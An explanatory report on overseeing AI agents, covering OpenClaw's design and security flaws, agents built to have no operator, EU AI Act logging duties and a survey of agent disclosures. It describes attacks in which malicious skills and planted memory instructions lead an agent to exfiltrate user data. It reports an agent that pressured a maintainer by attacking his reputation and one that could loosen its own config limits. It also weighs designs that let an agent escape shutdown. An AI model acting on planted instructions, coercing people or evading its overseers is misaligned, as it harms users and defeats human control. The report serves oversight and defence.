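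Open-weight models also benefit research. In July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to analyse its attack logs. The model's developer, Zhipu, later released another model that the committees describe as a cyber threat. Nobody else can switch off an open-weight model that someone is running, whether that person is investigating an attack or carrying one out.

Open weights move most decisions from the developer to thousands of deployers, and a regulator can inspect only some of them because it will never find the rest. The loss of Alibaba's oversight matters little for Airbnb, which has lawyers, customers and a head office. It matters much more when the deployer is an anonymous attacker, because the developer might have been the only party able to intervene.

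### Where outsiders can still intervene

As of October 2026, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a mix of procurement limits, technical defences and support for American competitors. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

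Cloud hosts are the nearest substitute for a central provider. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to act. A platform that offers Qwen by name knows which accounts use it and can stop serving it to all of them. A company that only rents out machines can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but it would have to search the customer's files to learn which model is running. A customer that loses access at one host can move the same weights to another or buy its own hardware.

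The committees want companies to keep better inventories, so they propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. For Composer 2, the list would name Moonshot's base model as well as Anysphere's. A useful entry would also record the version, the hash of the weights in use, who fine-tuned them, and which of the company's agents depend on them. With those details, Anysphere's customers could find out within hours whether a fault discovered in the base model affected them. But each supplier describes its own product, so a false or missing entry would pass along to every later buyer, and an auditor would struggle to prove the error from the weights alone.

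Procurement rules could give suppliers a reason to report accurately which models they use. The committees recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A government can enforce this fairly well because it can make a contractor disclose its models, and can inspect the records and cancel the contract if they are false. But a rule about a model's origin does little to make an agent auditable. It would allow an American model with no logs and exclude the bank's Qwen model even though the bank keeps complete records of it. Regulators who want to reconstruct an agent's actions should ask contractors for such records wherever the model was developed.

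The services an agent needs can also set conditions, such as a payment company's limit on refunds, regardless of which model the agent uses. Some services will prefer to exclude agents entirely. The Record reported in November that United Airlines would block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats. Such controls can stop a purchase or a transfer, but they don't affect work that stays inside a company. Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries, for example, may never pass through an outside service that could block one that contains a mistake.

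## OpenClaw and agents run on the user's own machine

Congress could question Airbnb about Qwen because Airbnb is a large company with known owners and offices. Individuals also run agents on their own computers, where nobody else may know about them. The most prominent software for this is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a hobby project. By May 2026 it had spread so widely that Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published *Case Study* (2026), a guide to running it safely.

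### How OpenClaw is built

OpenClaw is a harness whose central program, called the Gateway, runs continuously on the user's computer or on a server the user rents. The Gateway receives chat messages, sends them to a model along with relevant files and memories, and carries out the tool calls the model returns. It belongs to the same person as the agent, unlike a company's gateway, which checks agents on the company's behalf.

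Unless the user turns on a sandbox, the agent has the same permissions as the user account that installed it. It can open any of the user's files, run commands, and send messages through connected accounts. Users can add skills, which are files of instructions and code for particular jobs, such as querying a database. Many skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace where users submit their own.

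OpenClaw also lets the user choose the model. It can call a hosted model from Anthropic, OpenAI or several Chinese companies, or use a model that runs on the same machine.

OpenClaw began as a one-person hobby. Version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, included work from 933 contributors (Rudolph, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*). It added shared cloud sessions (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*), so several people can now work with one agent.

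### Who can change the settings and records

Most of the records an investigator would want are in one folder in the user's home directory. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists the settings file, the credentials for chat apps and model providers, and databases of full session transcripts. Any program or person with access to those files can read them, and users can delete old transcripts. As of May 2026, the Gateway's diagnostic logs went by default to a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart, according to IMDA.

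OpenClaw's permissions are in its settings file, and its *Security trust model* treats anyone who can edit that file as a trusted operator. The same page says that by default OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval, and that this is intentional.

The agent usually runs under the account that owns the folder holding its records, so without a sandbox it can edit them. This is level 0 on the scale that Nian and colleagues use for tamper evidence. Version 2.0 moved the transcripts from loose files into databases, which should prevent some accidental damage but doesn't stop anyone from changing an entry. For a time, the agent could also change some of its own restrictions. GitLab's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw in which the maintainers' list of protected settings left out some newer ones.

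OpenClaw always tries to remove passwords and similar secrets from its logs and transcripts, and users can't turn this protection off in the settings. But the code is open, so a user with some programming skill could still remove the feature.

### The same task with two models

Suppose a freelance translator asks the agent to delete duplicate files from a tax folder and email the rest to an accountant. The agent reads the files, writes and runs a short script to delete the duplicates, and sends the email. The translator can have the agent use either Anthropic's hosted Claude or a local copy of Qwen.

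| | Hosted Claude | Local Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading the files** | Anthropic receives whatever text the harness sends | Nobody outside sees anything |
| **Writing the script** | Anthropic can read the script and refuse to supply it | Nobody outside can read or refuse it |
| **Deleting the duplicates** | Anthropic sees only the result that the harness reports | Nobody outside sees anything |
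| **Sending the email** | The email company sees the message | The email company sees the message |
| **Cutting off the agent** | The translator or Anthropic | The translator |

If a fault makes the script delete the originals too, Anthropic may see only "done". It can cancel the translator's credential a minute later, but this won't stop a script that is already running or bring back the files.

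With the local model, the email is the only step an outsider can observe. If the translator had only asked the agent to tidy the folder, the sole record of the deletion would be the transcript on the same disk, which a badly written script could also delete.

A user who installs OpenClaw for privacy but connects it to a hosted model gets less privacy than they may expect. IMDA warns that the harness automatically sends files and emails to the model's provider, perhaps without the user realising.

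A local model also comes without a provider's classifiers, so the harness and operating system have to supply the limits. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an October test of OpenClaw with a small Qwen model on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. The sandbox was off, and OpenClaw's audit command had flagged this before the test. The refusal offers little assurance because it came from the model, which might have complied if the request had been worded differently.

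### Flaws, malicious skills and repairs

The number of reported flaws is large but hard to interpret. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, counted 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026, of which the maintainers closed 746 as invalid and published 535. He complains that people file reports to win credit for finding a hole in a famous project, and that some reports amount to "the agent runs commands". That complaint is reasonable, since the software is meant to run commands, but the maintainers themselves accepted the 535 reports they published, an average of nearly five a day.

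Malicious skills were a more direct threat to ordinary users. The security firm Koi Security found 341 on ClawHub on February 1 and 824 by February 16, according to IMDA. Some posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and installed software that steals data from Apple computers. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that more turned up in June.

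An attacker can also plant instructions in the agent's long-term memory. In IMDA's example, one stored instruction is to gather all the data for a financial report in one place, and another is to copy any combined dataset to an outside backup. Each looks harmless on its own, but when the user asks for a report weeks later, the agent sends the user's financial data to the attacker. An investigator would need to know where both instructions came from, and by then the user may have deleted the transcripts that would show this.

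In response, the maintainers now scan skills and plugins on ClawHub, partly through the malware service VirusTotal, and OpenClaw refuses to install a ClawHub release that the marketplace has marked as malicious and quarantined. In one month the team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose work the automatic scan had wrongly flagged. If users turn on command approvals, OpenClaw now looks inside nested commands, so that a deletion hidden within a harmless-looking wrapper doesn't pass. A set of 148 rules also checks new code for repeats of old flaws.

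OpenClaw's *Security* now calls the default settings conservative, whereas IMDA called them permissive in May. Both descriptions are partly true, because the defaults are fairly strict about who can reach the agent but loose about what it can do for anyone who reaches it. On an ordinary computer, the Gateway accepts connections only from that machine, and most chat channels answer a stranger with a pairing code instead of obeying the message.

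In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw that confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement, reports that the maintainers fixed every issue that needed action. One lesson was that software has to recheck permissions while a task runs, or a long-running agent can keep using access that its user has already revoked.

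Version 2.0 still stored secrets unencrypted and left a new sandbox for untrusted code switched off, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register. In the February paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had disabled the guardrails and given the agents administrator powers, which ordinary users don't get. The objection is fair, but it is weaker because an ordinary installation also runs commands without asking and has no sandbox unless the user adds one.

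### Restrictions on official use

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) adds that some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

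These details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The public record supports the general picture, though. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that a national vulnerability database published guidelines for OpenClaw and that the central bank warned about AI in finance. The reported notices applied to state workplaces and did not ban the software for the public.

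Singapore issued advice on OpenClaw rather than banning it. IMDA recommends keeping it out of critical systems, running it on a separate device, and giving it its own accounts instead of the user's.

An employer can enforce rules like these because it owns the computers and runs the network. A government could not withdraw OpenClaw from private homes with one letter, the way the US government withdrew Fable 5. It could press websites to stop distributing the code, but existing copies would keep running.

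### What model providers can do

Anthropic showed in April 2026 how much influence a provider has over a harness it doesn't control. Many OpenClaw users had connected the agent to their fixed-price monthly Claude subscriptions. On April 4, Anthropic stopped covering use through outside harnesses under those subscriptions and began charging for it separately. It explained that these tools "put an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*.

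The change was expensive for heavy users. The Next Web (2026) reported cost increases of up to 50 times. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst put the new cost of a personal assistant at 25 to 50 dollars a day, or roughly 750 to 1,500 dollars a month.

Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because an agent can work all day while a person stops to read and think. But Anthropic sells a competing harness, Claude Code, and Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February, so neither was neutral. Although Anthropic did not give safety as its reason, the episode shows that a provider can change what thousands of people do with their agents without touching their machines.

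Anthropic still lets OpenClaw users pay per use through an API key, a credential for software that calls the model directly. OpenClaw's June help page, *Anthropic*, also describes connecting through a Claude Code login on the same computer, and cautions that Anthropic can change the billing at any time. By November, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* barred outside developers from routing their users' requests through subscription credentials, and reserved the right to enforce this without notice.

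OpenClaw now runs OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own Codex harness by default, and users can have Codex's automatic reviewer judge risky actions instead of approving them manually. OpenAI's software can therefore check individual tool calls on the user's machine, a kind of influence that a provider supplying only the model doesn't have.

A user who dislikes either company's conditions can switch to another provider or to a local model. Providers therefore have the most leverage over people who want the best models, and the least over people who have decided to avoid supervision and will accept a less capable model.

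### Defensible design and the off switch

In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (March 2026), Li, Li and Li argue that fixing flaws one at a time will not make OpenClaw-like agents safe. They trace the danger to a combination of features. These agents read untrusted content, carry on without asking, accept extensions from strangers, and have access to files and credentials. Each feature is manageable alone, but together they allow hidden text on a web page to lead to a stolen password.

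They propose four principles. OpenClaw's user can switch off most of what would put them into practice.

| Principle | What it requires | What OpenClaw's user can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Least privilege** | Only the access that the current task needs | Grant the agent everything, which is close to the default |
| **Isolation** | A sandbox, with secrets kept out of the agent's reach | Leave the sandbox off |
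| **Extension governance** | Checks on a skill's publisher, permissions and status before it runs | Install skills from outside ClawHub |
| **Auditability** | A record of what the agent read, which tools and authority it used, and any approvals | Delete the record |

Li and colleagues propose a framework but did not test it. They argue that an investigator needs records of what the agent read as well as what it did. If the translator's agent deletes the original tax files, it may have misunderstood the request or obeyed an instruction hidden in one of the documents. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but a misunderstanding calls for narrower permissions, while a hidden instruction calls for finding out who wrote the document.

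Controls last longer when they sit outside the agent. IMDA recommends keeping the kill switch, network rules and logging out of the agent's reach, and the Singapore Consensus's companion report recommends the same for the kill switch. IMDA also recommends that a proxy hold the real credentials, much like the gateway Kumar and colleagues built, so that an attacker who takes over the agent cannot steal them. The attacker could still misuse the proxy while in control of the agent.

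A company can set this up so that employees can't undo it. But someone running an agent at home administers both the proxy and the agent, so the arrangement protects the user from attackers and the agent's mistakes but doesn't protect outsiders from the user.

### The case for letting users run their own agents

Privacy is the simplest argument for user-run agents. With a local model, no provider collects the information about users that worried Chan and colleagues.

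Ownership is another reason to run a model locally, because nobody can then raise its price overnight or withdraw it. The OpenClaw maintainers accept that user ownership limits their own power too. They intend to make ClawHub the safer source of plugins but leave other sources open, because OpenClaw "should not pretend users do not own their own machines".

The argument most relevant to oversight is that the person an agent serves may be its best supervisor. The translator knows which tax files matter, can read the full transcript, and can shut the program down without asking a company. Someone who buys a hosted agent may see only its final answer. Steinberger designed OpenClaw on the assumption that one trusted person would supervise each agent in this way.

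The assumption fails when people share an agent. Everyone who can message it can use its powers, so a stranger in a Slack channel might be able to get the owner's files by asking for them. The assumption also depends on the owner paying attention, and people who face constant approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

The defence is weakest when the agent harms somebody else. In February 2026 an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer's reputation to pressure the maintainer into accepting its code. Willison (2026) condemned the attack and urged OpenClaw users not to let their agents do this. The agent's owner could have stopped it, but had less reason to than the person under attack. Oversight by the user works well when an agent handles the user's own tax folder, but when it messages strangers, they also need a way to find its owner, or at least a website that will act on a complaint.

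### Agents designed to have no operator

Some developers want to remove the owner as well. They propose agents that hold their own money and cryptographic keys and run on many independently owned computers (decentralised infrastructure) instead of one company's servers. The motive is usually distrust of whoever would otherwise be in charge. For example, donors to a fund managed by an agent might want to know that the founder can't take the money or be pressured into closing the fund.

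Such an agent could generate the key to its cryptocurrency wallet inside a secure area of a chip, designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading the key. The agent would then earn fees, pay for its own computing, and sign its own transactions. OpenClaw is not such an agent, because each installation has an operator who can edit its settings.

The separate parts exist, but the complete design is still largely experimental. It is also difficult to verify, because a wallet used to pay for a server looks the same to outsiders whether or not a founder has kept a copy of the key. A founder who can still update the software or add money to the wallet is an operator in practice.

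Even an ownerless agent would depend on others who can refuse to serve it. Computing hosts can stop running it, although it may have copies elsewhere. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can refuse its transactions, which matters less if its hosts accept cryptocurrency. If it uses a hosted model, the provider can cut it off. To avoid that, it would need local weights and enough income to pay for the hardware. Banks, email companies and websites can turn it away as they can any other agent.

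Stopping it might therefore require several companies in different countries to act, and none of them could correct a mistake in its instructions. If it misread its rules and paid the wrong people, it could keep paying them until the money ran out. A founder can reduce this risk by giving a shutdown key to a court or a group of trustees, though this takes away some of the independence that donors wanted. The founder has to do this before launch, because nobody has the authority to add a key afterwards.

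## The logging and oversight duties of the EU AI Act

Most controls on agents are easiest to build early, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some of them for agents that do certain kinds of sensitive work. The Act is modeled on EU safety law for products such as toys and medical devices. Before selling a covered system, the developer (the "provider" in the Act) must check it against a list of requirements and declare that it complies. As of December 2026, the logging and oversight requirements do not yet apply.

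### Which agents count as high-risk

These requirements cover only "high-risk" systems, and the Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's classification depends on its use. An agent is high-risk if it screens job applications but not if it summarises meetings, even with the same model and harness.

Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment. A developer can claim an exemption for a listed use that poses no significant risk, but must document the reasoning and register the system.

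The online shop's refund agent would therefore normally have only transparency duties under the Act, such as telling customers that they are dealing with AI. The same is true of most coding agents and personal assistants. This is a weakness, because the list is based on what a decision is about and takes little account of what the agent has the power to do. A refund agent with an administrator's payment key can do more damage than an agent that ranks applicants for a summer job, but the Act requires a log only for the ranking agent.

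### Who owes what

| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | Developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| **14** | Developer | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| **19** | Developer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| **26** | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
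| **72** | Developer | Collect and review evidence of how the system works after sale |

The European Commission's *Article 12* lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The article lists no fields for a recruitment agent's logs. It doesn't mention approvals or tampering, so a log that anyone could edit might satisfy its wording.

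Article 12 narrows the developer's freedom somewhat by requiring the log to help people spot risks, monitor the system after sale, and identify a "substantial modification". A log that doesn't record when somebody connected a new tool would probably fail the last requirement.

The retention duties depend on who controls the log. Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers logs under the developer's control, and Article 26 has a matching rule for deployers. Whichever of the two hosts the agent will usually keep the log. Neither rule covers the company that runs the mail server, though its records may be the ones an auditor can best trust.

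Article 14 requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a "halt in a safe state". Suppose a recruiter stops an agent that has sent 150 of 400 rejection emails. The agent is in a safe state only if the recruiter can find out which candidates it has already emailed. An introductory passage of the Act, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. Nannini and colleagues reasonably conclude that a written instruction to the model is not such a limit, so the developer has to withhold the forbidden function from the agent's tools.

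Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily. This is weak protection, because few of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

Deployers have the most day-to-day duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to suspend a system if they have reason to think using it as instructed presents a risk, and to tell the developer and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, and must tell job candidates when such a system is helping to make decisions about them.

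### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared nine days earlier and postponed them. The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

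The Omnibus postponed only the part of the Act that contains the other four articles, so the duty in Article 72 to monitor systems after sale has formally applied since August. It probably has no effect yet, because the postponed part also contains the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

Systems first sold before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. For example, a developer that first sells a recruitment agent without a log in November 2027 can keep selling it to private companies after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Developers update agents often, so few agents will stay exempt for long. But the exemption gives developers a reason to release before the deadline and then delay a redesign,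 even one that would make the agent safer.

The technical standards are meant to turn phrases like "appropriate" traceability into specifications that engineers can implement. Once the EU has cited the standards in its official journal, a developer that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the drafts on logging and human oversight were still confidential working documents, and that Europe's standards bodies aimed to finish the most advanced drafts by the end of the year. In July, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still described the standards as unpublished and said the postponement gave time to finish them.

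The EU has given AI agents little specific attention. As of early 2026, its AI Office had issued no guidance on them and called its thinking "only preliminary". The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for classifying the bodies that test AI systems, where it falls under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

The Omnibus did strengthen the AI Office's powers to investigate. The office now supervises most agents whose developer also made the underlying model. It can order a company to explain its system, provide access to it, and retain data, with daily penalties for refusing some of its demands. METR, by contrast, could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

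### A recruitment agent with an eleventh tool

Suppose a software company starts selling a recruitment agent in January 2028. The agent has ten tools for tasks such as reading applications, ranking candidates and booking interviews, and the company assessed it with those tools connected before selling it. In March, a hotel chain that uses the agent connects an eleventh tool. It might be a calendar for booking meeting rooms, or an AI service that scores candidates' reliability from their social media posts.

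| | Room calendar | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|
| **Who logs its use?** | The agent's harness; whoever controls the log keeps it | The same, and probably the scoring service too |
| **Must anyone reassess the agent?** | Probably not | Probably the hotel chain |
| **Must the supplier cooperate?** | Only if it falls under the rule on written agreements | Yes, though the details depend on a written agreement |

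A well-designed harness records calls to any tool, including ones that customers add later. For the scoring service, it would show that the agent sent a name and received a score of 34, but not how the service produced that score.

The Act requires reassessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. The room calendar may be unplanned, but it's hard to see how it affects compliance. The reliability score could easily make the agent less accurate or bias it against some groups.

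If the score counts as a substantial modification, the hotel chain becomes the "provider" of the modified agent because it made the change. It takes on the software company's duties, including a new assessment. For recruitment systems, as for nearly all Annex III uses, this is a self-assessment. The software company must help by supplying documentation, information about known faults, and access for testing.

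A developer can avoid this duty to help by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This would work for the developer of a general-purpose harness whose terms ruled out recruitment, but not for the software company, whose agent is already high-risk. A hotel chain that used the harness for recruitment despite those terms would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the developer's help.

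The software company could have avoided much of the uncertainty by assessing types of tool in advance, for example any calendar that cannot read applications. Nannini and colleagues treat choosing a tool from a documented catalogue as ordinary behaviour that needs no new assessment. Testing every combination is impractical because an agent with *k* tools and *n* steps has up to *kⁿ* possible sequences of calls. Ten tools over five steps give 100,000 sequences, and an eleventh tool raises the total to 161,051. A developer can more realistically limit what each type of tool may do and test the sequences that seem most dangerous.

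### Whether the tool's supplier must help

Article 25(4) requires the developer of a high-risk system and the supplier of a tool used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. Nannini and colleagues see a gap, because no such agreement can exist when an agent finds a tool for itself during a task. They also argue that tool suppliers fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories.

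The practical problem is real, but Article 25(4) could be read more strictly. If every supplier needs an agreement, a developer may not be allowed to let a high-risk agent use tools from suppliers without one. The agent would then need a list of approved tools, which its harness could enforce. After Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, the Omnibus made breaches of the article punishable by fines, which gives developers a stronger reason to be cautious.

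The claim about suppliers is also too broad for the tools that matter most. A company that sells an AI service for judging job candidates is probably the provider of a high-risk system, with its own duty to log. An ordinary database that wrongly lists a candidate as a convicted thief could do just as much harm, but the Act puts no logging duty on its owner. The new fines apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't mention tool suppliers, so it isn't clear that the database's owner could be fined for refusing to cooperate.

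Suppliers that publish a tool under an open-source licence have no duty under Article 25(4), which probably exempts much of the software that connects agents to tools through MCP. The exemption is sensible for a volunteer who gives code away, but it leaves the job of examining the code to the hotel chain.

The software company may not know about the eleventh tool. Under Article 72, the company is expected to study how its agent interacts with other AI systems where relevant, and deployers have to pass on relevant information. The simplest remedy is to have the harness report each new connection to the developer, or block the connection until the developer has approved that type of tool.

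### When behaviour drifts

An agent can also change without a new tool, for example when its stored memories gradually alter how it ranks people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that developers cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent if they have no way to trace such drift, and call this "the current legal position". The Omnibus has since changed the timing, so this position is no longer current. Their conclusion is still partly right, because a developer that can't detect changes will struggle to show that its agent still meets the requirements. But Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is less than a complete account of every change. Nannini and colleagues also accept that developers need only address these problems to the degree the Act requires.

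They also write that no current agent framework produces an audit trail good enough for Article 12, partly because the logs don't show why an agent chose one tool over another. Article 12 requires events to be logged but doesn't mention reasons. Article 86 is a better basis for their demand because it lets people obtain an explanation of certain decisions made with Annex III systems. A hotel chain that has to explain a rejection will want to know what the agent relied on.

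### Keeping logs and protecting personal data

A recruitment log detailed enough to explain a rejection contains a lot of personal data, which might include the candidate's work history, messages and a mention of an illness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Most of the logged data will never matter to an investigation, but nobody can know in advance which candidate will complain.

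The AI Act settles only part of this conflict. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a baseline for deciding how long to keep data. The Act also lets data-protection law set a different period, so a job candidate who asks for deletion after three months is a difficult case. Six months may also be far too short to discover bias in hiring.

Dividing the log makes the conflict easier to manage. The hotel chain could replace names with codes and treat each part of the log differently:

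| Part of the log | Who can read it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, tools, scores and approvals, under a code for each candidate | Auditors and a few named staff | When candidates can no longer bring a legal claim |
| Applications, messages and tool results | A reviewer who records a reason | After six months, unless somebody has complained |
| The list that matches codes to names | The data-protection officer | When the chain deletes the coded records |

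The chain could also redact details that no decision should depend on, such as a photograph, before they enter the log. Each of these measures removes some evidence. After six months, an auditor could still see that the agent rejected candidate 2,207 with a score of 34, but could no longer check the score against the application. Coded records remain personal data as long as the list exists, so the chain can't keep them forever either.

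Bias tests need some of the most sensitive information, such as ethnicity, which a cautious company would leave out. The Omnibus lets companies use such data to find and correct bias if nothing else would work. They must restrict access, replace names with codes where possible, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They also may not let other parties see it, which protects candidates but, read literally, could keep an independent auditor from repeating the company's test.

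Spain's data-protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, it holds the organization that deploys an agent responsible for how the agent handles data, and recommends strict retention periods for the agent's memory. A company that carefully limits its logs still has a data-retention problem if the agent's memory holds data on every applicant.

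### Paperwork, small firms and the case for a mandate

Critics of mandatory logging expect it to produce documents rather than control. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for privacy professionals, notes that teams asked about human oversight often point to an organizational chart. Better evidence would include a named reviewer, the conditions that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Self-assessment makes the problem worse because nobody outside the company has to check the file before the agent goes on sale. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that the human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

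Much of the cost of documentation is fixed, so developers with fewer customers also pay more per customer. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs 200,000 euros, a developer with ten customers has to recover 20,000 euros from each, while one with a thousand has to recover only 200. The Omnibus acknowledges that the burden was heavier than expected and gives smaller companies a simplified form for technical documents, but it doesn't excuse them from logging. That seems reasonable, because a small developer can reuse a logging component from someone else's harness but has to write its own risk assessment.

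The argument for requiring logs by law is that buyers have little reason to ask for them. The hotel chain chooses and pays for the agent, and a good log may later be evidence against it. The rejected candidate would benefit from the log but has no say in the purchase. This lack of demand may partly explain why Wei found so few public agent projects with tamper-evident records. A legal duty also keeps developers who build proper logs from losing sales to those who don't.

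For recruitment, credit and similar decisions, this argument is stronger than the objections, because the people affected can't protect themselves by choosing another product. It supports a duty to keep logs more strongly than it supports the Act's particular wording. A standard that required logs to record approvals and tool changes, and to have some protection against tampering, would answer much of the complaint about paperwork, because an inspector could test whether a log met those requirements. Without such a standard, companies can comply with very different logs, some of which will be useless to an auditor.

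Guidance takes less time to introduce than law. Singapore's advice on OpenClaw appeared about six months after the software's release, while the AI Act's logging duties will apply more than three years after the EU adopted the Act. But a company in Singapore can ignore the advice without penalty. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum EU fine for most breaches of a developer's or deployer's duties as 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

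## Whether developers keep these features under commercial pressure

The AI Act's logging rules will not cover most agents, including the shop's refund agent and nearly all coding assistants. The developers of those agents decide which oversight features to build, and whether to keep them when customers complain or a rival omits them.

### What thirty products disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of commercial agents and documents 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. The products were chosen from 95 candidates and are general-purpose agents that people can use without programming skill and that either attract wide interest or come from a major developer. Thirteen are business platforms for building agents, twelve are chat applications with tools, and five work mainly by operating a browser or device.

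The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from price to emergency stops. They used public documents, demonstrations and emails from developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, and they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

The index has eight fields per product on safety, evaluation and social impact, or 240 in total. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these (56 per cent). Across all 1,350 fields, they found none for 227. If both counts use the same definition, only about 8 per cent of the other fields are empty, so developers describe their products fairly fully except on safety, evaluation and social impact.

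Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while the products from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one. Only four products had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two. Evaluating the agent itself matters because a model can behave very differently in a different harness, as OpenAI found after the July incident.

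The index also lists 21 products with no documented default for disclosing that they are AI. It reports this as most agents not disclosing by default, which is slightly stronger than the evidence. Business platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people. Six products send web requests that resemble those of an ordinary Chrome user, which is the practice Amazon and Perplexity are disputing. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests.

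An empty field doesn't prove a feature is missing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found nothing public, and "None" only when they could confirm an absence. HubSpot, for example, says an outside firm tried to break into its agent platform, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Many companies show such reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Still, a developer with a good unpublished evaluation had four weeks to mention it and nothing to lose by doing so. Few developers did, which is weak evidence that many of these evaluations don't exist.

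A filled field doesn't prove much either, because the index records what developers are willing to say in public, not whether their safeguards work. OpenAI is among the most thorough reporters in the index, and its staff still let the July tests run on after several alerts. The index is still useful because people who encounter someone else's agent have nothing else to go on.

### Speed and convenience

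Of the 30 products, 24 launched or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Developers competing at that pace can put off building an audit log more easily than a feature that appears in the demonstration.

Convenience also gives developers a reason to drop these features. ChatGPT Agent stops for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. According to the index, Perplexity's Comet keeps going after the user sends a request, and the user can't easily intervene until it finishes. A shopper comparing the two may well prefer the one that asks for approval less often.

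The effects of these pressures are usually hard to see, because developers don't announce the log fields they never built. Anthropic's rule on keeping customer data is unusual because the company publicly adopted it as a safeguard, described its drawbacks, and then changed it after customers objected.

### Thirty days of prompts

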